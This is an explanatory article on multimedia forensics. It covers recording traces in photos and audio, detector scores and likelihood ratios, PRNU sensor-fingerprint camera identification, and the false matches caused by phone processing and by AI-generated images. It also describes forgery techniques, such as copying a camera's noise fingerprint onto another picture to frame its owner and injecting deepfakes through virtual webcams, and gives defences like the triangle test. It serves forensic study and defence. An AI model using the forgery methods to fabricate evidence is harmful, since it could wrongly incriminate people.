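# Physical recording traces as evidence of authenticity, and how generators imitate or erase them

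## What marks does a real recording carry, and what could they prove?

Multimedia forensics is the study of whether pictures, sound recordings and videos are genuine, and where they came from. Much of it relies on the fact that no device records the world perfectly. A lens focuses colours at slightly different points, a sensor's pixels differ in sensitivity, a microphone picks up some frequencies more strongly than others, a room adds echoes, and a phone's software adds its own regularities. A measurable mark of this sort is called a capture trace. The counterpart in synthetic media is the generator trace, a measurable mark that a generative model leaves in its output.

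In the field's early years, the typical fake was a composite of genuine photographs. Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025) note in *Don't Guess, Escalate* that tests for noise patterns, sensor fingerprints and compression artefacts still work well on such simple cases, provided the examiner knows which cameras took the images and how the files were shared afterwards. A generative model needs no camera, so its output should lack a camera's marks. Those marks could therefore also be used to tell recordings from synthetic media. How well this works depends on what each mark proves and how easily a forger can produce the same mark without recording a real event.

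### A photograph, from light to file

A camera's lens leaves marks on the photo. No lens focuses all wavelengths at exactly the same point, so the red, green and blue versions of an edge don't quite line up, and wide-angle lenses also bend straight lines. The survey *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) describes forensic methods that use each of these flaws.

A camera's sensor measures light at millions of pixels, and its readings contain both random and fixed noise. The random noise occurs because light arrives as separate photons, so two readings of the same grey wall differ a little. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) therefore models each raw pixel value as a Poisson random variable, the usual description of a count of independent events. The fixed noise, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), is a pattern of slight differences in how strongly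 each pixel responds to light. The pattern comes from manufacturing and differs even between cameras of the same model. It stays the same from picture to picture, as Loison, Bammey and colleagues explain in *Photo Response Non-Uniformity Extraction and Detection*.

A sensor pixel measures the intensity of light but not its colour, so most cameras place a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the sensor, and each pixel records one colour. Software estimates the two missing values from neighbouring pixels, a process called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are therefore interpolated. Because the mosaic repeats, the interpolation leaves a faint periodic correlation between pixels, which produces sharp peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum.

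Demosaicing is one step in the image signal processor (ISP), the chain that turns a camera's raw sensor values into a finished picture. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) also lists denoising, white balance, colour and tone adjustment, sharpening and digital zoom. Finally, the phone compresses the picture, usually as a JPEG. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each, which lowers the noise and leaves a grid of small discontinuities along the block edges. Manufacturers implement the standard differently, and according to Verdoliva, even the way a program rounds numbers (up, down or to the nearest integer) leaves a detectable mark.

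### An utterance, from mouth to file

Speech goes through a similar chain, and Neri and Virtanen (2025) write it as a formula in *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection*. For a single microphone it reduces to

$$X(f) = S_0(f)\sum_k S(f,\theta_k)\,H_k(f)\,M(f,\phi_k) + N(f)$$

Here $S_0(f)$ is the strength of the speech at frequency $f$. The sum runs over every path $k`$ by which sound reaches the microphone, such as straight through the air, off a wall, or off the ceiling and then the table. For each path, $S$ describes how the talker's head and mouth radiate sound in that direction, $H_k$ describes what the room does to the sound on the way, and $M$ describes how the microphone responds to sound arriving from that angle. $N$ is background noise.

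People hear the room term as reverberation. In an example from *EnvId* (2024), a glass breaks beside a wall, and the microphone picks up the crash and then its reflection. Everything in the surroundings that absorbs or reflects sound contributes to the pattern. The microphone term differs even between two units of the same model, so they record a voice slightly differently. *Mobile Device Identification via Sensor Fingerprinting* (2014) reports that commodity microphones typically have a tolerance of about 2 decibels either way around the specified response.

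SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Audio Authentication*, a guide for forensic examiners from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, describes several marks left by a recorder's electronics and software. Components can add a small constant voltage, which shifts the whole waveform off its midline. The power grid can induce a faint hum at the mains frequency. The codec, which compresses the sound for storage or transmission, changes the long-term spectrum and leaves statistical signs of each round of compression. According to the guide, the voltage offset can change with the recorder's settings or location, and its average over a recording is rarely conclusive alone.

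### Marks of a device, a class and a body

PRNU and the small deviations of a single microphone are unique to one device. *Boon or Bane* (2026) describes sensor noise as the standard way to test whether an image came from a particular sensor. For sound, *Fingerprinting Smart Devices Through Embedded Acoustic Components* (2014) reports an experiment with 15 Motorola handsets of the same model. A classifier identified which handset made a recording with an F1 score of about 93% for instrumental music and 99% for speech. The F1 score combines missed and mistaken identifications. Because the experiment used only 15 phones, it does not show how well the method would identify one phone among millions.

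Other marks are shared by a whole class of devices. Cameras of the same model usually share a demosaicing algorithm, JPEG settings and lens design, so the traces these leave can rule out a model but cannot identify one unit. Salvi, Leonzio and colleagues (2024) built the *POLIPHONE* dataset to study the equivalent traces in phone audio. They played the same speech, music and noise to 20 phone models in an anechoic (echo-absorbing) room, so that differences between the recordings would come from the phones. They used one handset per model, so it is unclear how much of a difference comes from the model and how much from the individual handset. Reverberation is evidence of where a recording was made rather than which device made it.

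Some marks come from the living body in front of the camera or microphone. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2016), an international standard for systems that recognise people by face, voice or fingerprint, lists anatomical characteristics, such as how skin and blood absorb light; involuntary reactions, such as the pulse or the iris's response to light; and voluntary reactions, such as a movement made on cue. Liveness detection tests whether a sample comes from a living person present at the sensor. Presence is the harder part to establish, because a good video of a living person may preserve some of the same marks.

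### Four claims

"This recording is real" can mean at least four things, and people slide easily from one to another:

- A sensor recorded this. Lens flaws, demosaicing patterns and sensor noise bear on this claim.
- This particular sensor recorded it. Only device-unique marks such as PRNU can support that.
- A live person was present. This needs marks of a living body, and some reason to think that they reached the sensor directly.
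- The event took place. No capture trace bears on this directly.

Even in ordinary cases, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Someone who photographs a screen showing a generated picture of a riot gets a file that an identifiable sensor did record, even though there was no riot. A scene staged with hired actors also has live people in front of the camera, but the event it appears to show still didn't happen. *Media Forensics* (2016) uses a simple model in which a natural scene passes through acquisition and perhaps further processing, and the analyst receives only the resulting file. Any inference from that file to the scene has to assume something about what was in front of the lens.

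Phones have made even that inference less safe. Some image signal processors now contain AI modules that fill in detail the optics never resolved. Masud and colleagues show a distant licence plate after AI-based zoom, in which the letters R and M have become A and N, and an 8 looks like a B. The plate number is wrong even though a real sensor recorded a real car and nobody edited the file afterwards. They consider most of this invented detail harmless, as it is mainly sharper edges and texture, but see a danger in zoom and low-light enhancement.

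Conversely, a portrait restyled with a generative tool may lose its capture traces and still show the same person in the same place. In *Beyond Real or Fake*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose scoring camera evidence and scene content separately. They argue that a single "fake" label confuses a file's processing history with the truth of what it depicts.

### Attacks at the sensor and behind it

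A forger can attack a live system, such as a bank's remote identity check, in two ways. In a presentation attack, the forger shows or plays a fake to a real camera or microphone, for instance by holding up a tablet with a video of the victim's face. In an injection attack, the forger bypasses the system's sensor and feeds the fake to the software in place of the sensor's signal. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft for a future standard, gives the example of a deepfake video that reaches a face-recognition service through a virtual webcam, a program that the service treats as a physical camera.

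The two attacks leave different capture traces. The tablet's pixels, glare and edges pass through the real camera along with the face, so a detector can look for them. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, a talk by the editor of the draft standard, points out that an injected video loses little or no quality and avoids the tests for a screen. But it has not passed through the camera that supposedly took it, so that camera's own marks should be missing unless the forger has added them. The older ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the capture device. Europe published a technical specification for injection, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024, and the international version was still in development when Biometric Update covered it in July 2026 in *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

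### What a detector's number means

A detector usually turns a recording into a single score. In ASVspoof, a series of public challenges in detecting fake speech, a higher score means that an utterance is more likely to be bona fide, that is, a genuine sample recorded live from the person it claims to represent. A fake that someone makes or presents to pass as bona fide is a spoof. Someone must then choose a threshold and accept everything at or above it. Suppose a detector gives whole-number scores from 0 to 10, and a tester runs it on 1,000 genuine recordings and 1,000 fakes (the numbers are invented):

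| Score | Genuine recordings | Fakes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 10 | 800 | 1/80 |
| 3–4 | 40 | 150 | about 1/4 |
| 5–6 | 120 | 40 | 3 |
| 7–10 | 830 | 10 | 83 |

With the threshold at 5, the detector rejects 50 genuine recordings and accepts 50 fakes, an error rate of 5% for each. Because the two rates are equal at this threshold, the detector's equal error rate (EER) is 5%. Raising the threshold to 7 reduces the share of fakes accepted to 1% but increases the share of genuine recordings rejected to 17%.

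The EER is convenient for ranking detectors but a poor guide to using one. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) argue this in *ASVspoof 5* because an operator must set the threshold before seeing the recordings, and because rejecting genuine speech and accepting a fake rarely matter equally. Their challenge replaced the EER as its main measure with one that weights the rejection rate for genuine speech about 1.9 times as heavily as the acceptance rate for fakes.

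The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the recording is genuine than if it is fake. Scores of 5 and 9 both lead to acceptance, but their likelihood ratios are 3 and 83. The probability that the recording is genuine also depends on what else is known. If other evidence makes a recording nine times more likely to be fake than genuine, a ratio of 3 brings the odds of genuine to fake to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance that it is genuine. A ratio of 83 brings the odds to 83 to 9, or about a 90% chance.

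This is why forensic guidance prefers the ratio to a verdict. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) calls it the logically correct framework for interpreting evidence. The examiner reports the ratio, and the court sets the threshold for a decision from the prior odds and the consequences of error, as *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) explains. A raw detector score becomes a likelihood ratio only after calibration on recordings of known origin. The result is only as good as the match between those recordings and the case, since the "fakes" column describes only the fakes that the tester collected.

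### Two kinds of trace, and how the first loses its value

A capture trace is evidence that a recording device was involved, and a generator trace is evidence that a model was. A file can pass through both, so finding one trace doesn't rule out the other.

Detectors differ in whether they look for traces of recording or traces of generation. In *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection*, Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2025) train their detector's feature extractor only on camera photographs, by making it predict details such as the camera model and focal length. It learns what photography looks like without reference to any generator. Many speech detectors look for traces of generation instead. *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* (2026) argues that most data-driven speech detectors have been responding to the marks of the vocoder, the component that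 turns a description of speech into a waveform. A vocoder also leaves such marks on natural speech if someone passes a real recording through it. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that, in practice, a detector that associates codec artefacts with fakes may reject a real voice that a neural codec has merely compressed.

The absence of a trace is weaker evidence than its presence, whether the trace comes from a camera or a generator. Routine resizing and compression can remove the capture traces from a genuine photograph, and *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) reported that most forensic traces quickly become unreliable after such processing. A detector may find no generator trace in a fake because it was not trained on that generator's output.

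A capture trace is strong evidence only as long as fakes rarely carry it. In the table, 10 of the 1,000 fakes score 7 or more, so such a score favours "genuine" by 83 to 1. If forgers raised that number to 415, the ratio would fall to 2 to 1, even if the genuine recordings stayed the same. Forgers could do this in three ways.

A generator can learn these marks from the real recordings it trains on, which contain capture traces along with faces and voices. In principle, a model that reproduces the statistics of its training data closely enough will reproduce those traces too. Marks common to many cameras should be easier to learn this way than the PRNU of one sensor, which few of the training pictures would share.

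Software can add these marks to synthetic speech after it is generated. A harmless example is *OSynth* (2026), a collection of synthetic meetings for testing how well AI systems follow discussions. Its software gives each artificial speaker a seat in a simulated room, computes how sound would travel from that seat to a shared microphone, and applies that effect to the voice. The resulting track has plausible reverberation and microphone colouring, though it was made without a real room or microphone.

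Someone can also record the fake again. Replay means playing a sound aloud and recording it, and recapture means displaying or printing a picture and photographing it. The marks of the final microphone or camera are then genuine, but the second recording also adds marks. In Neri and Virtanen's formula for replayed speech, a complete earlier recording replaces the original utterance, then passes through a loudspeaker and a second set of room paths. The result contains the echoes of the first room inside those of the second. A replay detector can look for this double reverberation, among other things.

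## How does sensor noise link a picture to one camera?

Photo-response non-uniformity is a pattern too faint to see, and in any single photograph the scene and random noise hide it. Forensic examiners recover it by combining many photographs from one camera, then search for the same pattern in the picture they are investigating.

### From many photographs to one fingerprint

The standard model describes the reading of each pixel as

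$$I = I_0 + I_0K + \Theta$$

Here $I_0$ is the brightness that a perfect sensor would record, $K$ is the pixel's fixed deviation, and $\Theta$ is all other noise. A pixel with $K = 0.01$ reads 1% too high, so a brightness of 100 becomes 101 and 200 becomes 202. The values of $K$ for all the pixels form the camera's fingerprint. Because $K$ multiplies the light, the fingerprint is weak in dark areas. It vanishes in badly overexposed areas, where every pixel reads the maximum.

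Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification*, set out the procedure compactly. The examiner runs a denoising filter $F$ over the photograph to get an approximation of the scene, and subtracts this from the original. The remainder is the noise residual:

$$W = I - F(I) \approx IK + \text{other noise}$$

The residual also contains some edges and texture, because no filter separates noise from detail perfectly.

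Suppose the other noise typically amounts to 3 brightness levels. At a pixel with a brightness of 100 and a $K$ of 0.01, the fingerprint contributes only 1 level, so one photograph reveals almost nothing about it. But $K$ stays the same from photograph to photograph while most of the noise changes. With $N$ photographs, the examiner can estimate it as

$$\hat K = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i I_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i^2}$$

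This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of $K$ that makes the observed residuals most probable if the other noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every photograph. It is also the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin on a plot of residual against brightness. If a pixel has brightness 50, 100 and 200 in three photographs, and residuals of 2, 0 and 3, the formula gives 700/52,500, or about 0.013. A plain average of the three ratios $W_i/I_i$ would give 0.018, because it gives the darkest picture, where the fingerprint is faintest, as much weight as the brightest. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of photographs. At a brightness of 100, it would be about 0.03 with one photograph and 0.004 with fifty.

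Examiners prefer photographs of something bright and featureless, such as a clear sky, so that the residuals contain little of the scene. They then clean the fingerprint estimate by subtracting the average of each row and column and filtering the frequency spectrum. This removes regular patterns left by demosaicing and JPEG compression. Specialists call these patterns non-unique artefacts because many cameras share them. If one remains, two different cameras can appear to have the same fingerprint.

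### Correlation and the threshold of 60

To test a new picture $J$, the examiner computes its residual $W_J$ and multiplies the fingerprint by the picture's own brightness, since that product is the pattern the camera should have left. The next step is to calculate the normalised correlation between the two:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}(W_J,\; J\hat K)$$

Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a genuine match may reach only 0.02, which means the fingerprint accounts for 0.04% of the variation in the residual. That can still be very strong evidence because the picture has so many pixels. If two unrelated noise patterns have $n$ independent pixels each, their correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$. For 4 million pixels the standard deviation is 0.0005, so a correlation of 0.02 is 40 standard deviations above zero.

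Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph aren't fully independent, which makes chance correlations larger than this formula predicts. The usual score, peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), therefore measures the chance level from the pictures themselves. Software slides the fingerprint across the residual and computes the correlation at every possible shift. It then compares the highest value with the rest:

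$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{\rho_{\text{peak}}^2}{\text{mean of }\rho^2\text{ at shifts away from the peak}}$$

The mean excludes a small area around the peak, commonly 11 by 11 shifts. With ideal noise, PCE is roughly the square of the number of standard deviations, so the correlation in the example would have a PCE of about 1,600. The usual threshold of 60 corresponds to 7.7 standard deviations, or a correlation of about 0.004 in a picture of 4 million pixels.

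An uncropped picture should match with no shift. If the picture may be cropped, the examiner has to accept a peak at any shift, and the largest of several million chance correlations will often score between 25 and 30. With ideal noise, the largest score would still exceed 60 in only about two such searches in 100 million.

### Tests from 2006 to 2025

Lukás, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) introduced the basic method in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*. An examiner extracts the noise from several pictures from one camera to form a reference pattern, then correlates new pictures with it. The researchers reported needing more than 50 reference pictures per camera for the best accuracy. Their university's announcement, *Research links digital images, cameras* (Barker, 2006), compared the method to matching a bullet to a gun by its scratches. The comparison depends on no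 two sensors being alike. Kirchner (2022) is more cautious, writing that manufacturing imperfections "are believed to" make every sensor unique.

Three years later, *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification* (Goljan, Fridrich and Filler, 2009) reported the first very large test, on over a million Flickr pictures taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. At a threshold of 60, the method recognised 97.6% of the pictures from the camera in question and falsely matched about 1 in 100,000 of the others, according to *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río, 2025). That false-match rate is hundreds of times higher than ideal noise would produce, so even then some of the cameras probably had more noise in common than chance would explain, unless a few Flickr accounts shared a camera. A match was still nearly 100,000 times more probable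 if the picture came from that camera than if it came from another, provided that nobody had copied the camera's fingerprint onto it.

In *PRNU-Bench*, Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu (2025) tested the method on newer devices and under harder conditions. They collected 12,960 photographs from 126 sensors in phones, tablets, webcams and other cameras, some released as recently as 2024. All the photographs show the same office. The researchers took the fingerprints from pictures of one side of the room and tested on pictures of the other, so a program could not succeed by recognising the scene. For the evaluation, they used 76 sensors and estimated each fingerprint from only five ordinary photographs.

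The classic method ranked the correct sensor first for 29% of the test pictures, with an equal error rate of 21%. For the researchers' system, the figures were 74% and 10%. Ordinary correlation multiplies the fingerprint by the residual at each pixel and adds up the products. Their system also passes the whole map of products to a neural network, which they trained on the other 50 sensors to tell matches from non-matches.

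These results are consistent with those of 2009 because the tests differed. Five pictures of an office give a much noisier fingerprint than fifty of a clear sky, and picking one sensor out of 76 is a different task from checking a single suspect. Croitoru and colleagues also shrank the pictures. With the best existing denoiser and ordinary correlation, the correct sensor ranked first 59% of the time at 1,400 by 1,400 pixels, 41% at 1,024 by 1,024 and 13% at 768 by 768. An examiner who has the original file and the suspect's phone can do much better.

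### Patterns that phones share

Most of the errors in *PRNU-Bench* come from a fingerprint that is too faint. Phones have also introduced false matches with high scores. Albisani, Iuliani and Piva (2021), in *Checking Prnu usability on modern devices*, found that pictures from one phone could match another phone of the same brand. This happened in portrait mode, which blurs the background, but also in the default mode, and even when they built the fingerprint from featureless pictures.

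To find out how common this was, Iuliani, Fontani and Piva (2020), in *A leak in PRNU based source identification*, downloaded over 33,000 Flickr pictures from 45 phone models and 25 other camera models. They built a fingerprint for each user from 20 to 35 pictures, then compared it with pictures that other users had taken with the same model. The share of these comparisons that exceeded a PCE of 60 varied enormously:

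| Model and resolution | False matches |
|---|---|
| Samsung Galaxy S7, 12 megapixels | 0% |
| Apple iPhone 11 Pro, 12 megapixels | 8.5% |
| Samsung Galaxy S10, 12 megapixels | 18.1% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 20 megapixels | 27.4% |
| Huawei Mate 20 Pro, 40 megapixels | 0% |
| Fujifilm X-T30, 26 megapixels | 99.2% |

Serial numbers in the Fujifilm files confirmed that the pictures came from different cameras. A higher threshold would not solve the problem either, because false matches often scored well above the median genuine match.

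This makes a match much weaker evidence. If the question is whether a picture came from a suspect's Galaxy S10 or somebody else's, and 18.1% of pictures from other S10s match, the likelihood ratio for a match cannot exceed 1/0.181, or about 5.5, so the figure of nearly 100,000 from the older test doesn't apply. But these comparisons were all between devices of the same model, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a phone of a different make would match. Iuliani and colleagues point out that police forces around the world rely on the technique and that it has been used as evidence in court, citing a 2011 federal case in Alabama.

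Nisar Bhat and Bianchi (2022), in *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification*, explain the false matches by adding one term to the standard model:

$$I = I_0 + I_0K + \Theta + \varepsilon$$

The new term $\varepsilon$ is a pattern that the phone's software adds to some pictures. Two pictures from different sensors will correlate if both contain it, but not if only one does. A phone may therefore give correct results on one picture and false matches on the next. The model fits the Galaxy S10e very well. Among pictures labelled as affected, 99.8% of pairs from different phones exceeded the threshold. For the Mate 20 Pro the figure was only about 10%, perhaps because its different modes add different patterns.

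One such pattern comes from Apple's portrait mode. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez, 2025) examines it. The phone estimates how far away each part of the scene is and blurs the background. Blurring also smooths out the noise, which would make the background look unnaturally clean beside a sharp face, so the software adds artificial noise to the blurred parts. It scales a fixed base pattern by the local brightness and the camera's light-sensitivity setting, and different owners' phones use the same pattern. Because the artificial noise depends on brightness, as PRNU does, the standard test readily picks it up, and it correlates more strongly than the sensor's own fingerprint. Excluding the blurred regions from the test greatly reduces the false matches.

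Samsung's pattern is harder to avoid because it occurs in ordinary photographs. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found the same diagonal pattern in the global versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+, and most comparisons between these phones gave a PCE above 60. On their own S10, the pattern appeared in pictures from both the wide and the telephoto camera, which have separate sensors, so it cannot be PRNU. The American versions use a different chip and do not share the pattern, which may be why Iuliani and colleagues saw almost no false matches for the S9 while Albisani and colleagues could not get a usable fingerprint from it. The newer S models seem to have lost the pattern, but the mid-range A53 to A56, the last of which came out in 2025, have similar ones. Most comparisons between two phones of the same A model gave a PCE above 10,000.

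On phones that can save raw sensor data, examiners can avoid this problem by building the fingerprint from raw files, which bypass the processing that adds the pattern. A fingerprint built from the S10's raw files matched 94% of that camera's ordinary photographs and none from the other affected S-series phones. But the examiner needs the actual phone to take the raw pictures, and the mid-range models cannot save them.

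### Generated pictures that match real phones

An image generator has no sensor, but its pictures contain noise, and repeated patterns in that noise could in principle match a phone's. Klier and Baier's *Boon or Bane* describes a test of this with pictures from ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4. Most were photorealistic and showed everyday scenes or events that might cause public alarm. The researchers took 22 phones of 17 models from the data of Albisani and colleagues and built a fingerprint for each from featureless pictures. They also built a fingerprint for each generator at each of three resolutions, from only three pictures each. This left 51 ChatGPT pictures and 99 Firefly pictures for testing. They found that the noise in generated pictures varies with brightness much as it does in phone pictures, so they applied the standard formula for sensor noise.

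Every ChatGPT picture matched all 22 phones at the usual threshold of 60. For Firefly the false-match rate was 61%, and every phone had false matches. An examiner who compared one of these pictures with many phones would notice that something was wrong, since it cannot have come from all of them, but one who tested only the suspect's phone would see an apparently good match. *Boon or Bane* warns that someone could generate a picture of child abuse to incriminate another person, and that the standard test might then wrongly confirm that the person's phone took it.

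The phones known for false matches with each other did no worse than the rest, which suggests that the shared patterns described above were not the cause. By contrast, generated pictures matched their own generator's fingerprint at the same resolution with a median PCE of about 60,000 for Firefly and 550,000 for ChatGPT. At a different resolution, the median fell to between 30 and 35, roughly what a search over all shifts gives by chance.

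The researchers then repeated the tests using only the central 512 by 512 pixels of each picture and fingerprint. The false matches disappeared for both generators and all 22 phones. The generators' fingerprints still matched their own pictures at the same resolution, with median scores of about 3,400 and 85,000.

It is less clear why cropping works. The researchers blame an anomaly in the corner of generated pictures, because they found the correlation peak at the last corner pixel. But they found that peak in correct matches between generated pictures and their generators, not in the false matches with phones. In many correlation programs, a corner of the output also represents zero shift, where any properly aligned match should peak. Cropping also made the pictures and fingerprints equal in size, so the software no longer had to pad the smaller one with zeros, and it left far fewer shifts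 to search.

Cropping may also make the test miss genuine matches. *Boon or Bane* reports that cropping does not harm identification, but its figures for this are for generators' fingerprints, which are exceptionally strong. A 512 by 512 crop keeps about 2% of a 12-megapixel photograph. If the correlation stays the same, PCE falls in proportion to the number of pixels, so a genuine phone match scoring 2,000 would drop to about 43 and fail. A crop that size seems more useful for checking a suspicious match than for replacing the full test.

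The experiment used only two generators and rather old phones, and the researchers want others to repeat it on more varied pictures. The rates of 100% and 61% may not hold for other generators or later versions of these two. But 51 pictures each matched 22 phones, which is enough to show that a PCE above 60 does not prove that a camera took the picture.

### When no match appears

A picture without the expected fingerprint may still be a real photograph, because routine processing can hide the fingerprint, as it can any capture trace. The test requires the picture and the fingerprint to line up pixel by pixel. *Exploiting PRNU* (2024) lists cropping, resizing, lens-distortion correction and video stabilisation among the operations that make the fingerprint unreliable unless the examiner reverses them.

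A camera can shift parts of the noise pattern before anybody edits the file. In high-dynamic-range (HDR) mode, a phone merges several frames to capture both bright and dark areas, and shifts parts of the picture slightly to align the frames. In one Samsung picture, Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found that the pattern in the top-left block had moved by 5 pixels along one axis and 3 along the other. In the bottom-left block, it had moved 3 pixels the opposite way along the second axis. Because the shifts differ between blocks, no single shift can line up the whole fingerprint with such a picture. The researchers attribute the S10's remaining missed matches, 6% of its own photographs, to HDR.

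Even with an untouched file, a failed match is evidence only about the camera that the examiner tested. In the 2009 test, pictures failed to match their own camera 2.4% of the time and almost always failed to match someone else's. A failed match was therefore about 42 times more probable if the picture came from another source, which could be a different camera or an image generator. Both a photograph from an unknown camera and a generated picture without any misleading pattern would nearly always fail the test, so the likelihood ratio between those two explanations is close to 1. To rule out a real photograph this way, the examiner would need the fingerprint of every camera that could have taken it.

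## Can one camera's noise be copied onto another picture?

Yes, and the forger doesn't need access to the camera. Anyone with enough of its photographs, such as those on the owner's social media accounts, can estimate its fingerprint with the same formula an examiner uses. Software can then brighten or darken the pixels of any other picture in the fingerprint's pattern. The picture looks no different, but its noise residual now correlates with the camera's fingerprint, and the standard test measures only that correlation.

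Goljan and colleagues compare the fingerprint to a spread-spectrum watermark, a faint, noise-like pattern that a publisher adds across a whole picture and later detects by correlation. Watermark researchers already knew that a forger could copy such a pattern from one picture to another. A publisher can change the pattern from picture to picture, but a camera owner is worse off because the sensor leaves the same fingerprint on every photograph and the owner cannot replace it.

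Even a small chance of copying greatly weakens a match as evidence. In the 2009 Flickr test, a match had a likelihood ratio of nearly 100,000 in favour of the camera in question. If 1 in 1,000 pictures from other cameras carried a planted copy of the suspect's fingerprint (an invented figure), that ratio would fall to just under 1,000. It could be far lower where somebody has a motive to frame the suspect.

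### What the forger copies by accident

The forger's estimate averages the residuals of the $N$ stolen pictures, which reduces their other noise without removing it. If all the pictures are about equally bright, and the residuals are scaled by that brightness, the estimate is roughly

$$\hat K_{\text{forger}} \approx K + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Theta_i$$

where $\Theta_i$ is the leftover noise of stolen picture $i$. The forgery therefore contains a faint copy of the noise in every stolen picture. A genuine photograph from the same camera shares only the PRNU with them.

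In the earlier example, the other noise amounts to 3 brightness levels and the fingerprint to 1. With ideal noise, if the forger used 20 stolen pictures, each would correlate with the forgery 45% more strongly than the shared PRNU predicts. The excess would be 18% with 50 pictures and 9% with 100. Fernández-Menduiña and Pérez-González (2022), in *On the Information Leakage Quantification of Camera Fingerprint Estimates*, confirm that estimated fingerprints reveal considerable information about the pictures used to make them. They treat this as a threat to privacy, but it also gives a framed camera owner a defence.

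### The triangle test

Goljan and colleagues built their triangle test on this leak. The owner compares the suspicious picture $J'$ with one of their own photographs, $I$, that the forger may have used. They also need a fingerprint $\hat K_A$ made from pictures that the forger cannot have had, such as new ones. These form the corners of a triangle, and the sides are three correlations:

- $c(I,\hat K_A)$, between the owner's photograph and the fingerprint
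- $c(J',\hat K_A)$, between the suspicious picture and the fingerprint
- $c(I,J')$, between the residuals of the two pictures.

If the two pictures have only PRNU in common, their correlations with the fingerprint determine how strongly they should correlate with each other:

$$\hat c(I,J') = c(I,\hat K_A)\; c(J',\hat K_A)\;\frac{\mu}{q^2}$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the owner's fingerprint, where 1 is perfect. The factor $\mu$ adjusts for the pictures' content, because two pictures that are bright in the same places share more of the fingerprint. For example, $\mu$ is 1.25 if both pictures have brightness 150 in the left half and 50 in the right, and 0.75 if one of them has the halves swapped.

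With $\mu$ and $q$ both equal to 1, correlations of 0.10 and 0.15 with the fingerprint predict a correlation of 0.015 between the pictures. An actual value of 0.022 would suggest that they share something else. But correlations vary a good deal from picture to picture, so the owner first has to find out how well the formula predicts them. For this, the owner takes photographs that the forger certainly did not use, plots actual against predicted correlations, and fits a straight line with slope $\lambda$. The test then identifies $I$ as stolen if

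$$c(I,J') - \lambda\,\hat c(I,J') > t$$

The owner sets $t$ so that an innocent photograph exceeds it only, say, once in 1,000 times.

Goljan and colleagues took six Flickr pictures from a Canon PowerShot A520 and planted the fingerprint of a PowerShot G2 on them. They chose the conditions they thought would most favour the forger. To calibrate the test, they used 669 photographs that the G2 had taken over about four years and that were not used in the forgeries. When the fingerprint came from 20 stolen pictures, the test identified all 20 for each of the six forgeries.

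They also tried a variant for an owner who has none of the stolen pictures but does have two forgeries. If the forger planted the same estimated fingerprint on both, they share its leftover noise, so the second forgery can take the place of $I$. The researchers made 147 more forgeries for each number of stolen pictures and tested whether each shared extra noise with the original six. The ranges below are across those six, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000:

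| Pictures the forger used | Stolen pictures identified | Other forgeries identified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 82–99% |
| 50 | 60–100% | 63–95% |
| 100 | 20–76% | 40–85% |

Detection weakens because each of the $N$ stolen pictures contributes only $1/N$ of the estimate, so its excess correlation shrinks while the random variation stays about the same. The worst results in both columns are for a picture in which overexposed sky covers more than a quarter of the area. The formula wrongly assumes that the fingerprint is present in that sky.

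The test is more useful than the middle column suggests. If the forger used 100 pictures and the owner identifies only 20 of them, that is still overwhelming evidence of forgery, because a set of 100 innocent photographs would produce even one false alarm only about one time in ten. But an owner with 1,000 candidates should expect about one false alarm, so a single flagged picture proves little.

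### Pooled tests and the replies to them

A pooled test combines the evidence from many candidate pictures, including those that individually fall short of the threshold. In one example with 100 stolen pictures, Goljan and colleagues drew 40 candidates at random from a set in which half were stolen. The pooled test detected the forgery 99% of the time, while testing one picture at a time identified 48% of the stolen ones.

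The original pooled score has a flaw. It treats a correlation well below the prediction as evidence of forgery, just like one well above it, although copied noise should only raise correlations. Barni, Santoyo García and Tondi (2018), in *An Improved Statistic for the Pooled Triangle Test against PRNU-Copy Attack*, keep the sign of each deviation:

$$V = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}(d_i)\left(\frac{d_i}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

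where $d_i$ is the difference between the actual and predicted correlation, and $\sigma$ is its usual spread for innocent pictures. A deviation of two standard deviations upwards adds 4 to the score, and one of two downwards subtracts 4. In their hardest case, the forger used 1,000 pictures, the owner tested all of them, and the pictures were only 1,024 pixels square. The new score detected 95% of forgeries and the old one 8%, at a false-alarm rate of 3%.

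In the invented example above, a match that also passed this test would have a likelihood ratio of about 16,000 instead of just under 1,000. But the test would flag 3 in 100 genuine photographs as forgeries, a high rate for a court.

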